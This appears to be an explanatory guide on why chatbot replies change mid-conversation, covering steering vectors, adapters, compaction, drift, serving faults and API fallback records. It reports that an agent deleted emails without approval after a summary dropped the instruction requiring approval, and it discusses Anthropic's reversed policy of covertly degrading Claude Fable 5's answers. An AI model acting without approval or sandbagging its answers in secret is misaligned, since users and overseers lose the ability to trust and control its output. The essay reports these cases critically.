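Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W to get Wx. An adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W → W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trains adapters of rank 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows. Together, B and A would contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. A provider can therefore keep several adapters in memory beside one model and apply a different one to each request.

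With the adapter on, the layer computes Wx + BAx. The BAx term depends on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input. An adapter could in principle be trained to weaken answers about training language models while leaving answers about soap almost untouched. A steering vector doesn't require this training, only a set of contrasting examples.

### Reasoning effort

Many models write out reasoning before they reply, and the reply depends on both that reasoning and the context. At a lower effort setting, the model has the same weights but usually reasons for less time and has fewer chances to catch a mistake. The setting may be a line of text in the context, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

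Lowering effort can have little effect on performance when the model finds the task easy. Anthropic reports that on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Claude Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort, using about 42,000 tokens per attempt, and 99.8% at extra-high effort, using about 100,000. Only one of 240 proofs lost marks from more than one judge, a low-effort attempt in which the model proved a restricted case and did not claim a full solution. More effort isn't always better. On Vending-Bench, which tests running a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort, not at the maximum.

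A cut in effort could explain why Dana's chatbot never gave the quantity of lye, since that takes some arithmetic. It would not explain as well why the chatbot stopped using her name and making jokes.

The table also includes a hidden change to the prompt, for comparison.

| Intervention | What changes | Does the model name change? | Does the visible text change before the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
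| Steering vector | Activations | No | No |
| Adapter | The weights in effect for that request | Not unless the provider gives the adapted version its own name | No |
| Reasoning effort | The amount of reasoning, and sometimes a line in the context | No, though the product may display the effort level | Any displayed reasoning may be shorter or longer |
| Hidden prompt change | The context | No | No |

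### How precise steering is

A provider would want a steering vector to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Ong and colleagues tested whether vectors do this in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative, and tried to build a vector for each. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. The researchers then applied these vectors at five strengths, and another model scored each reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

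On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but far larger than the roughly 0.007 points from random vectors. Steering initiative in the smallest model affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

Many of the side effects made replies more elaborate or more terse, a pattern that accounted for about 64% of the variation in the results. Dana might therefore notice replies becoming shorter or less forthcoming when the provider was trying to change something else.

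The side effects are hard to guess from the vectors themselves. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When two behaviours each affected the other, the effects went in opposite directions in 18% to 26% of cases. Using only unsteered text, Ong and colleagues could predict the direction of the largest side effects 68% to 78% of the time. All these results depend on scores given by a model, and human raters agreed with its ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours they checked.

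Luo and colleagues tested whether a vector works because of the concept it is named after. Their vector, meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts), had a larger average effect than any of 320 random vectors of matched strength. Random vectors are an easy comparison because in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the vector being tested. The researchers also rebuilt the vector 320 times after randomly swapping which example in each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these scrambled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, though all four happened to point in much the same direction as it did. On at least seven of the 128 test items, the real vector made the model more sycophantic.

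A vector may also work less well outside the setting it was built in. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) built 36 vectors from prompts about style and found that their effects dropped significantly in summaries and emails. Combining several vectors made the text less coherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose opposite forms produce clearly separate activations. Steering can have dangerous side effects, such as the harmful answers that steered models gave in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

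A large provider can test a vector more thoroughly than these researchers could, and may have better methods. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), for example, describes a way to find the least disruptive change that still achieves a set amount of steering. But the evidence gives some reason to doubt a provider's claim that steering will limit one ability and change nothing else, unless the provider publishes its tests.

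### The Claude Fable 5 case

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch post named three subjects that would trigger a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor). Anthropic described a fourth subject only in section 1.5 of the model's 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces that section in full and calls the subject's omission from the launch post misleading.

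The fourth subject was the development of frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and specialised chip design. Anthropic would secretly make Fable 5 less effective on these requests, but expected "minimal behavioral impact" otherwise. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

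Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

The reaction was fast and hostile. On the day of the release, Jonathon Ready, a developer whose blog post Willison linked to, drew attention to the passage. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned AI". In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage".

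Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as to the secrecy, so a visible notice would not fully address their objections. Willison welcomed the later change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to start the visible fallback to Opus 4.8 that week. Developers using its programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

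### What Anthropic actually used

In the original passage, Anthropic introduced prompt changes, steering vectors and adapters with the words "methods such as" and did not specify which it had used. In the revised card, Anthropic confirms that it launched a first version, which "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That phrase fits a steering vector or an adapter better than an added prompt, but could cover all three.

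According to the revised card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Anthropic tracked these failures out of concern for the model's welfare, and reports that the launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress. It does not report how much worse the launched version made the model's answers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes steering Mythos 5 in experiments on whether the model was aware of being graded. This shows that the company could steer the model, but not that the safeguard steered it.

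There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic launched hidden limits on Fable 5, but users can only guess whether a steering vector caused a particular bad answer from that week.

Some news reports described the mechanism wrongly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and Futurism says researchers were moved to less powerful models. The original policy ruled this out. A researcher who relied on these reports and checked which model had answered would have found Fable 5, and might have wrongly concluded that nothing had changed.

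### How many people the limits could affect

Even if the limits affected only 0.03% of requests, or three in every 10,000, they could have affected much of a particular team's work. If all of those requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

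The figure also doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were mistakes, as mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless request in 10,000, about a third of flagged requests would be false alarms. mkotlikov adds that no outsider could check the estimate, since Anthropic had neither published its definition of frontier development nor had the classifier independently audited.

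### The case for silence

The main argument for hiding a safeguard is that a determined misuser who sees a block learns that the system has detected something and can adjust the next attempt. A mediocre answer is much harder to learn from. Anthropic made a related argument about speed in a statement that Willison reproduces. The company said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and launch them quickly with very few false positives.

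Later events partly support the claim about false positives. When Anthropic announced the visible version, it warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader thought the work was still good and would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

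The essay points out that if silence protects so well against misuse, it is strange that Anthropic used visible blocks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse could do more immediate harm. One possible answer is that Anthropic had more time to prepare those classifiers. Silence would then be a way to meet a launch date, which is a weaker justification than necessity.

### The costs of silence

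Users can't report a mistake they don't know about. The person whose question about protein caused a downgrade could write about it because the downgrade was visible. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic relaxed the biology blocks to reduce such false positives. It isn't clear how much complaints contributed to that change, but a hidden safeguard would have produced hardly any. Its scope could also grow while users noticed, at most, a general decline in quality.

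Secret changes also give users reason to doubt replies that nobody has altered. Ready trains his own search-ranking model for a small travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he wrote, he could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes AI safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 for the same reason.

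How reasonable this doubt is depends on the user. Suppose an unaltered model gives a bad answer 5% of the time and the hidden limits always produce one. For a user whose requests are affected at the average rate of 0.03%, a bad answer has about a 0.6% chance of coming from the limits:

0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.006

For a team with 30% of its requests affected, the same calculation gives about 90%. Dana would have almost no reason to suspect this policy, but an engineer building a training system would have had a very good reason to. Ready falls somewhere in between, and he could not tell where because Anthropic had not drawn a clear line around frontier development.

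The policy was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published commitments. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic thinks the model should behave. The constitution tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately performing below its ability). In Anthropic's defence, the constitution is about the model's own conduct, and the company disclosed the policy in the system card. But users get the same kind of weakened answer whether the model or the company decides to hold back, and they can't tell from a general disclosure which answers are affected.

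### Specifications for whole systems

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the case exposed a gap in documents such as Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These describe how a company trains its model to behave, but the company can still change that behaviour while the model is in use. A model trained to be impartial could be steered to favour a company or government whenever a classifier detected a certain subject. Governments could also press companies to use such tools once they exist.

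Forethought proposes that companies publish a "system spec" covering everything that shapes a reply, including classifiers and any changes made while the model is running. Alternatively, a company could declare that its existing model specification also applies to every product built around the model. Forethought also wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions, and to prominently disclose any permitted interventions.

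If such a specification had applied the constitution's rule on sandbagging to the whole system in June 2026, the hidden limits would have broken that rule. Anthropic would have had to either remove the limits or write in an exception where customers could find it before they relied on Fable 5. It could have disclosed the exception without publishing the details of what its classifier detects.

Without outside checks, the main protection would come from employees. An engineer told to build a hidden intervention could compare it with the published rule and object or report it, which is harder when no rule clearly applies. If the facts came out, customers could also hold the company to a definite promise.

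Outsiders might not discover such an intervention, however. A tester who sent 10,000 ordinary requests to a system with a 0.03% intervention rate would trigger it about three times, and those three weak answers would be lost among hundreds that were weak for ordinary reasons. If the intervention applied only to one organisation, testers elsewhere would never trigger it. Critics learned of the Fable 5 limits because Anthropic had published them, so the case doesn't show that outsiders could detect limits a company kept secret.

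Forethought accepts that a pledge gives rather weak protection and expects third-party verification to follow. An auditor would need to see which vectors, adapters and prompt changes the company can apply, what triggers them and how often it uses them. Checking the published model alone would miss them, because the system around it can change the answers even when its weights are exactly as described.

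## Ruling out drift, lost context and faults

Dana's stiff reply about lye may have a cause that nobody intended. Replies vary by chance, and a model's behaviour can drift as a conversation grows. The product may have dropped or summarised old messages, or changed what it gives the model from memory and tools. The company may have released an update during the conversation, or a server may have developed a fault. Several of these can change a chatbot's replies as abruptly as an injected instruction or a second model would.

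### Random variation

Anyone who reads enough replies will get an odd one by chance. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are unusually stiff, a conversation with 40 replies has an 87% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The user is also more likely to remember that reply than the ordinary ones around it.

Chance affects a chatbot's answers more in a conversation than in replies to single questions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran each task ten times on each of 15 models and measured the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the user supplied the details over several turns, the gap averaged about 50 points out of 100, more than twice as large as when the user gave the whole task at once. With the temperature set to zero, GPT-4o's gap fell to 2.8 points for single messages but was still around 30 in conversations.

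A chance error in one reply can also spoil the next several, which looks to the user like a lasting switch to a weaker model. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer before they have all the details, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on that answer in later turns.

Regenerating the reply about lye once will not be enough for Dana to rule out chance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* selected 60 edits to earlier replies that had strongly affected a conversation's outcome and ran each three times at temperature zero. Only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

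### Drift over a conversation

Early evidence of drift came from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave two copies of a model different system prompts, such as one requiring every reply to be in French, and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the message to one copy with a test question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the system prompt. Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually adopted the other copy's. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, attention to the system prompt fell sharply from one turn to the next. This is consistent with falling attention causing the drift but does not prove it. Both models are now very old.

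Laban and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. They took tasks from six areas, including coding, maths and summarising, and split each into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says how many snowballs Jay needs, how many he makes in an hour and how fast they melt. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received the full task at once.

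Models given the same pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Performance fell even when the researchers split a task over only two turns. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it got when given the full task at the start.

Newer models have the same weakness, though perhaps a milder one. When *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated the comparison in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. Dana also reveals her recipe a little at a time, so her chatbot's answers could get worse without any hidden change.

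Answer quality can fall sharply within the first few turns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3, with most of the loss at the first follow-up. The follow-ups may have been harder to answer, but a user would notice the decline either way.

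These experiments mostly measured correctness. The closest evidence on changes of manner comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. The researchers recorded the activations of three open-weight models in their usual assistant role and in 275 other roles, such as a pirate or a consultant. The average difference in activations between the assistant and the other roles gave them a direction for measuring how close a reply is to the model's usual manner. They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual manner when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature.

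This movement depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. A change of subject can therefore alter a chatbot's manner within one turn. Lu and colleagues found that practical how-to questions kept the models in their usual manner, which was close to traits such as "calm" and "methodical" and far from traits such as "flippant" and "goofy". If Dana's jokes had drawn her chatbot away from that manner, a practical question about lye might have brought it back. The study did not test this, and its models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

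A chatbot with an assigned style may also drift back towards its default. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models a sarcastic or cold style. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially GPT and DeepSeek, and the cold ones became warmer. This drift could explain why a formal chatbot becomes friendly, but it is a poor explanation for a friendly one turning cold.

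In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in 57 real sessions, mostly coding. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared the answer with the one the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. A Claude model said it had no preferences after the filler, but chose Python after the real session. The researchers also tested 23 models on one long session, and 17 moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

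Across all the sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. In tests of newer models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted at all, and Fable 5.1 fell in between. The exact size is uncertain because scores from the different models used to grade the answers differed even in the direction of the average shift. Still, the shift appeared early, so a change within the first few turns does not rule out drift.

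Starting a new conversation removes drift because it removes the text that caused it. It also removes any reminder triggered by the conversation's length, so a return to normal in a new chat doesn't show which of the two caused the change. How suddenly the change began is more informative, because such a reminder takes effect all at once, while drift is gradual.

### Old text left out or summarised

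When a conversation no longer fits in the context window, the product often replaces some of the text with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model. Developers call this compaction. It changes the context all at once, so the replies can change suddenly too.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding session with Qwen3.8-27B. Just before the first compaction, the model chose a way to do what the user wanted. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from the moment before compaction. With no compaction, the model kept to its plan in all 15 runs, but with the software's default summary it did so in only 13 of 35. When GPT-6.1 Terra continued the session from the default summary, it kept to the plan in none of 20 runs.

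Woolford and Suzuki's own compaction method did better, at 24 of 35 with Qwen. It keeps all the user's messages and the model's visible prose word for word. These rates come from one session and could be very different elsewhere, but the experiment shows that compaction alone can make the same model reverse a decision.

Summaries tend to preserve the task better than the user's wishes about how to do it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints.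 The benchmark scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how early summarising began. So a chatbot can seem as capable as before while ignoring a request it has followed for hours.

Compaction may remove the instruction that kept the model cautious. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the conversation was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the user's next message reduced the number to 13.

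If Dana had asked for a chatty tone at the start, she could ask for it again. If the chatbot immediately became chatty, that would fit lost context or drift better than an operator's instruction to be formal, because such an instruction should outrank her request.

Eight short turns would not normally fill a context window, though a long file or web page might. Dana could check by asking what she had planned to use as moulds. If the chatbot could not answer correctly, earlier text had probably been dropped from its context, because a second model would normally receive the whole transcript. A correct answer would be weaker evidence that nothing was lost, since a summary of the conversation could keep the yoghurt pots and omit her request about tone.

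### A missing system prompt, memory and tools

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul. It referred to Paul as someone else and told its user, in a Discord chat, that it could not send messages on Discord. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that a series of automatic checks just before the incident had gradually displaced the agent's personality. But 46 tests with the instructions about Paul in place, including an exact replay of the incident, produced no failures.

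The fault was in the software, which sent those instructions when a session began but not when it resumed. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the instructions every time. Failure could occur after a single automatic check and was no more likely after 15, which is strong evidence against gradual drift. Restoring the instructions partway through a conversation brought Paul back in all five attempts.

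Paul's user could not have found the fault by rereading the conversation, because the whole visible history was still there. The instructions may also have disappeared before the first odd reply. In all 20 sessions where they were missing after a friendly exchange with a person, the chatbot kept Paul's identity in its next reply. Dana's chatbot could also stay chatty for a while by following its earlier replies, then turn stiff when the subject changed.

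Memory and tools can also change for ordinary reasons. The product might save a note from another of Dana's chats, or its search service might stop working. Such a change would mostly affect particular facts or abilities, but a saved note that Dana liked formal answers could also affect the tone. In that case, the stiffness should also appear in her new chats and disappear when she turns memory off.

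### Product updates in Claude Code

During much of March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers | Users' complaints after the change |
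| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | More than a week of investigation |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code | Removing lines of the prompt and running a wider set of tests |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the tool seemed frozen. It announced the change in the product and let users choose a higher level, but most kept the new default. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had reduced intelligence only slightly.

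The second change was meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software would delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude still had a record of what it had done, but increasingly not of why. The deletions also broke the prompt cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

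This bug would have looked much like a mid-conversation intervention. A programmer could have a good session in the morning, take a long lunch and find Claude forgetful all afternoon, even though the model name on the screen hadn't changed. The clues were that the forgetfulness began after a break of more than an hour and stopped in a new session. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes partly hid it during internal testing.

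For the third change, Anthropic deliberately added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran more tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had not intended the instruction to harm Claude's coding.

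The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected. If a model performs badly in one product but well when called directly, the product is the more likely cause.

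### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Faults can also come from the machines that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) reports that some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, starting on 5 August. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming version with a million-token context window, and they gave worse replies to ordinary requests.

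At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a small error rate can reach many people. At 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, if the errors are independent.

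In practice the requests were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the one before. A user could therefore get several good replies and then a run of bad ones, much as if the conversation had moved to a weaker model. The model was still Sonnet 4, so a correct label would not have revealed the fault. The error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

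Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens that sometimes missed the top one. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

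Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. So the lack of an announcement from a provider is only weak evidence that there is no fault. Anthropic stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

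### Comparing the traces

The table shows the usual pattern for each unintended cause. An update can change almost anything, so its row is the least certain.

| Cause | Onset | Does the topic matter? | In a fresh conversation | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | One odd reply, sometimes with lasting effects | Only through how often odd replies occur | Usually gone | No shared starting date |
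| Drift | Gradual, or within the first few turns | Often | Gone at first | Similar effects in similar conversations |
| Dropped or summarised text | Sudden, when the context fills up | Very little | Gone until the context fills up again | Mostly people with very long conversations |
| Missing system prompt | Sudden, often when a session resumes | Some messages reveal it sooner | Gone if the software sends the prompt at the start | People using the same software |
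| Product update | Sudden | Depends on the update | Usually still there | Many, from about the same date |
| Serving fault | Sudden, often intermittent | Very little | May disappear and return | Many, with conflicting reports |

A shared starting date suggests a common cause, but that cause may be a deliberate change rather than a fault. ChatGPT's safety router, which was deliberate, also produced a burst of complaints within days. The symptoms can help distinguish the two. Stray Thai characters in an English reply suggest a fault, since no provider would choose to put them there.

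For Dana, the topic is the best clue. Suppose she opens several new chats, asks about lye in half of them and lavender in the rest, and gets stiff replies only about lye. A faulty server, a lost system prompt or a full context window would be very unlikely to affect only the chats about lye. That would leave an intervention triggered by the word "lye" or a model that is more careful with caustic chemicals.

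## Reading labels, response fields and published prompts

Before Dana opens a dozen new chats about lye, she can check whether the product recorded what happened at turn 8. The operator of her soap assistant can check more, because its software receives information that the app may never display. The table lists the usual records in the order to read them, strongest first.

| Record | What it can establish | What its absence leaves open |
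|---|---|---|
| Notice or model label in the app | The provider switched models, and usually to which one | A switch the product does not announce |
| Model field and event records in an API response | Which model answered and whether another declined first | An added instruction, or a hidden change to the same model |
| Client log | Which model name the servers sent back for that request | Anything that happened while logging was off |
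| Status page | A fault affected many users at a certain time | A small fault, an account restriction or a deliberate change |
| Published system prompt | The provider gives the model a certain rule as standard | Reminders, feature instructions and the operator's own prompt |
| The chatbot's own account | Very little without another record to support it | Everything |

These records are much better for detecting a model switch than an added instruction. The model's name doesn't change when an operator inserts a line about safety, and it didn't change when Anthropic secretly limited Claude Fable 5. The best record of an inserted line is the operator's saved copy of the request, which Dana can't see.

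### Notices and labels in the app

A notice that the model has switched is strong evidence, because a provider is unlikely to announce a switch it didn't make. A label on a reply is somewhat weaker evidence, because the app might take the name from the user's selection rather than from the model that answered.

In the OpenAI forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reports that replies mid-conversation were labelled "GPT-5 used" and suspected either a hidden switch or a wrong label. OpenAI's safety router did move people off GPT-4o mid-chat in 2025, so a real switch is quite plausible. The model can also change without the label changing. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user says that in August 2026 replies were still labelled "5.6 Sol used" when the accompanying data attributed them to GPT-5.5 mini.

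Sometimes two labels on the same reply disagree. LyraHalewick, in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, describes selecting GPT-5.5 Thinking but getting replies marked GPT-5.4 Thinking from 29 April 2026. In the user's exported data, the default_model_slug field named GPT-5.5 Thinking, but resolved_model_slug named GPT-5.4 Thinking on every message. Another person in the thread had the same problem on the website, but the Android app labelled the same message GPT-5.5.

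Either GPT-5.4 wrote the replies and the Android app displayed the user's selection, or GPT-5.5 wrote them and the website and the export had the wrong name. LyraHalewick, a translator who pays close attention to style, noticed a sudden change in tone on 29 April, which is evidence for a real switch. After about two weeks the website showed GPT-5.5 again for both users. OpenAI did not say in the thread which explanation was correct.

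When such fields conflict, the resolved model name is better evidence than the default one, because a field that stores the user's choice stays the same even if a router sends the message to a different model.

### A fallback in one API response

The clearest records come with replies from a provider's programming interface, or API. In Anthropic's example of a fallback, the developer's software requests Claude Fable 5, a classifier declines the request as a cybersecurity risk, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers. The response contains these parts:

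| Part of the response | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Top-level model field | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| First content block, of type "fallback" | From Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because of a refusal in the category "cyber" |
| Second content block, of type "text" | The reply |
| usage.iterations, first entry, of type "message" | Fable 5: 535 tokens in, 0 out |
| usage.iterations, second entry, of type "fallback_message" | Opus 4.8: 412 tokens in, 264 out |

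The top-level field names the model that produced the returned message. The fallback block marks the switch from one model to the other and records the reason, although the category can be empty. The usage.iterations list has an entry for every attempt, including the declined one. Fable's zero output tokens mean the classifier stopped it before it produced any output.

A fallback_message entry does not prove that the second model answered the user. If every model in the chain declines, the response is the last model's refusal, and that attempt gets a fallback_message entry too. The operator should also check stop_reason, which is "end_turn" in the example and would be "refusal" if the last model had declined.

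Suppose this happened when Dana asked about lye at turn 8, and she asks about lavender at turn 9. Sticky routing sends the new request straight to Opus. The response has no fallback block because Fable never ran, so no model declined the request. The top-level field still names Opus, and usage.iterations has a fallback_message entry for Opus but no message entry for Fable. An auditor who searched only for fallback blocks would find the switch at turn 8 but could wrongly conclude that Fable had returned at turn 9.

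The model name at the start of a streamed reply can also be misleading. The stream begins with an event called message_start, which names a model. If the classifier declines before any output, the event isn't sent until the second attempt, so it names Opus. If the classifier stops Fable after two sentences, message_start has already been sent with Fable's name. The correct name arrives later, in the fallback block and in the usage.iterations list at the end of the stream. An operator who logs only the first event would attribute the whole reply to Fable, though Opus wrote most of it.

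Without streaming, the same interruption looks like an early refusal, because Fable's unfinished text is gone and the fallback block comes first. The remaining clue is that Fable's entry in `usage.iterations` has more than zero output tokens.

Operators can also miss refusals. Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response (code 200), so software that checks only for errors won't count it. If the operator's own code retries the request with a second model, the refusal and the second model's answer are separate responses. The answer alone would look like an ordinary reply from Opus, so the operator would need both responses to reconstruct what happened.

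### Codex users find GPT-5.2 in their logs

In February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, discovered a model switch in their own logs before the app notified them. One wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex had worked normally since the morning of 12 February, then suddenly became much slower and felt very different. The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex, but after turning on logging, they found that the event marking a completed response listed gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

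The slowness alone would have been poor evidence, because another user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* had complained that the new model itself seemed about three times slower than the previous one. The log entry is much stronger evidence because it shows the model and version for one particular response.

OpenAI's published policy gives the likely reason. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), released on 5 February. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. At first, most of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a user with a flagged account could lose GPT-5.3-Codex even during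 routine work.

The policy page warns that the system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A bug reportedly flagged additional accounts by mistake until OpenAI fixed it. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, but a follow-up in *Ask HN* reports a second switch for someone who had already done so. The log doesn't show whether the policy, the bug or something else caused it.

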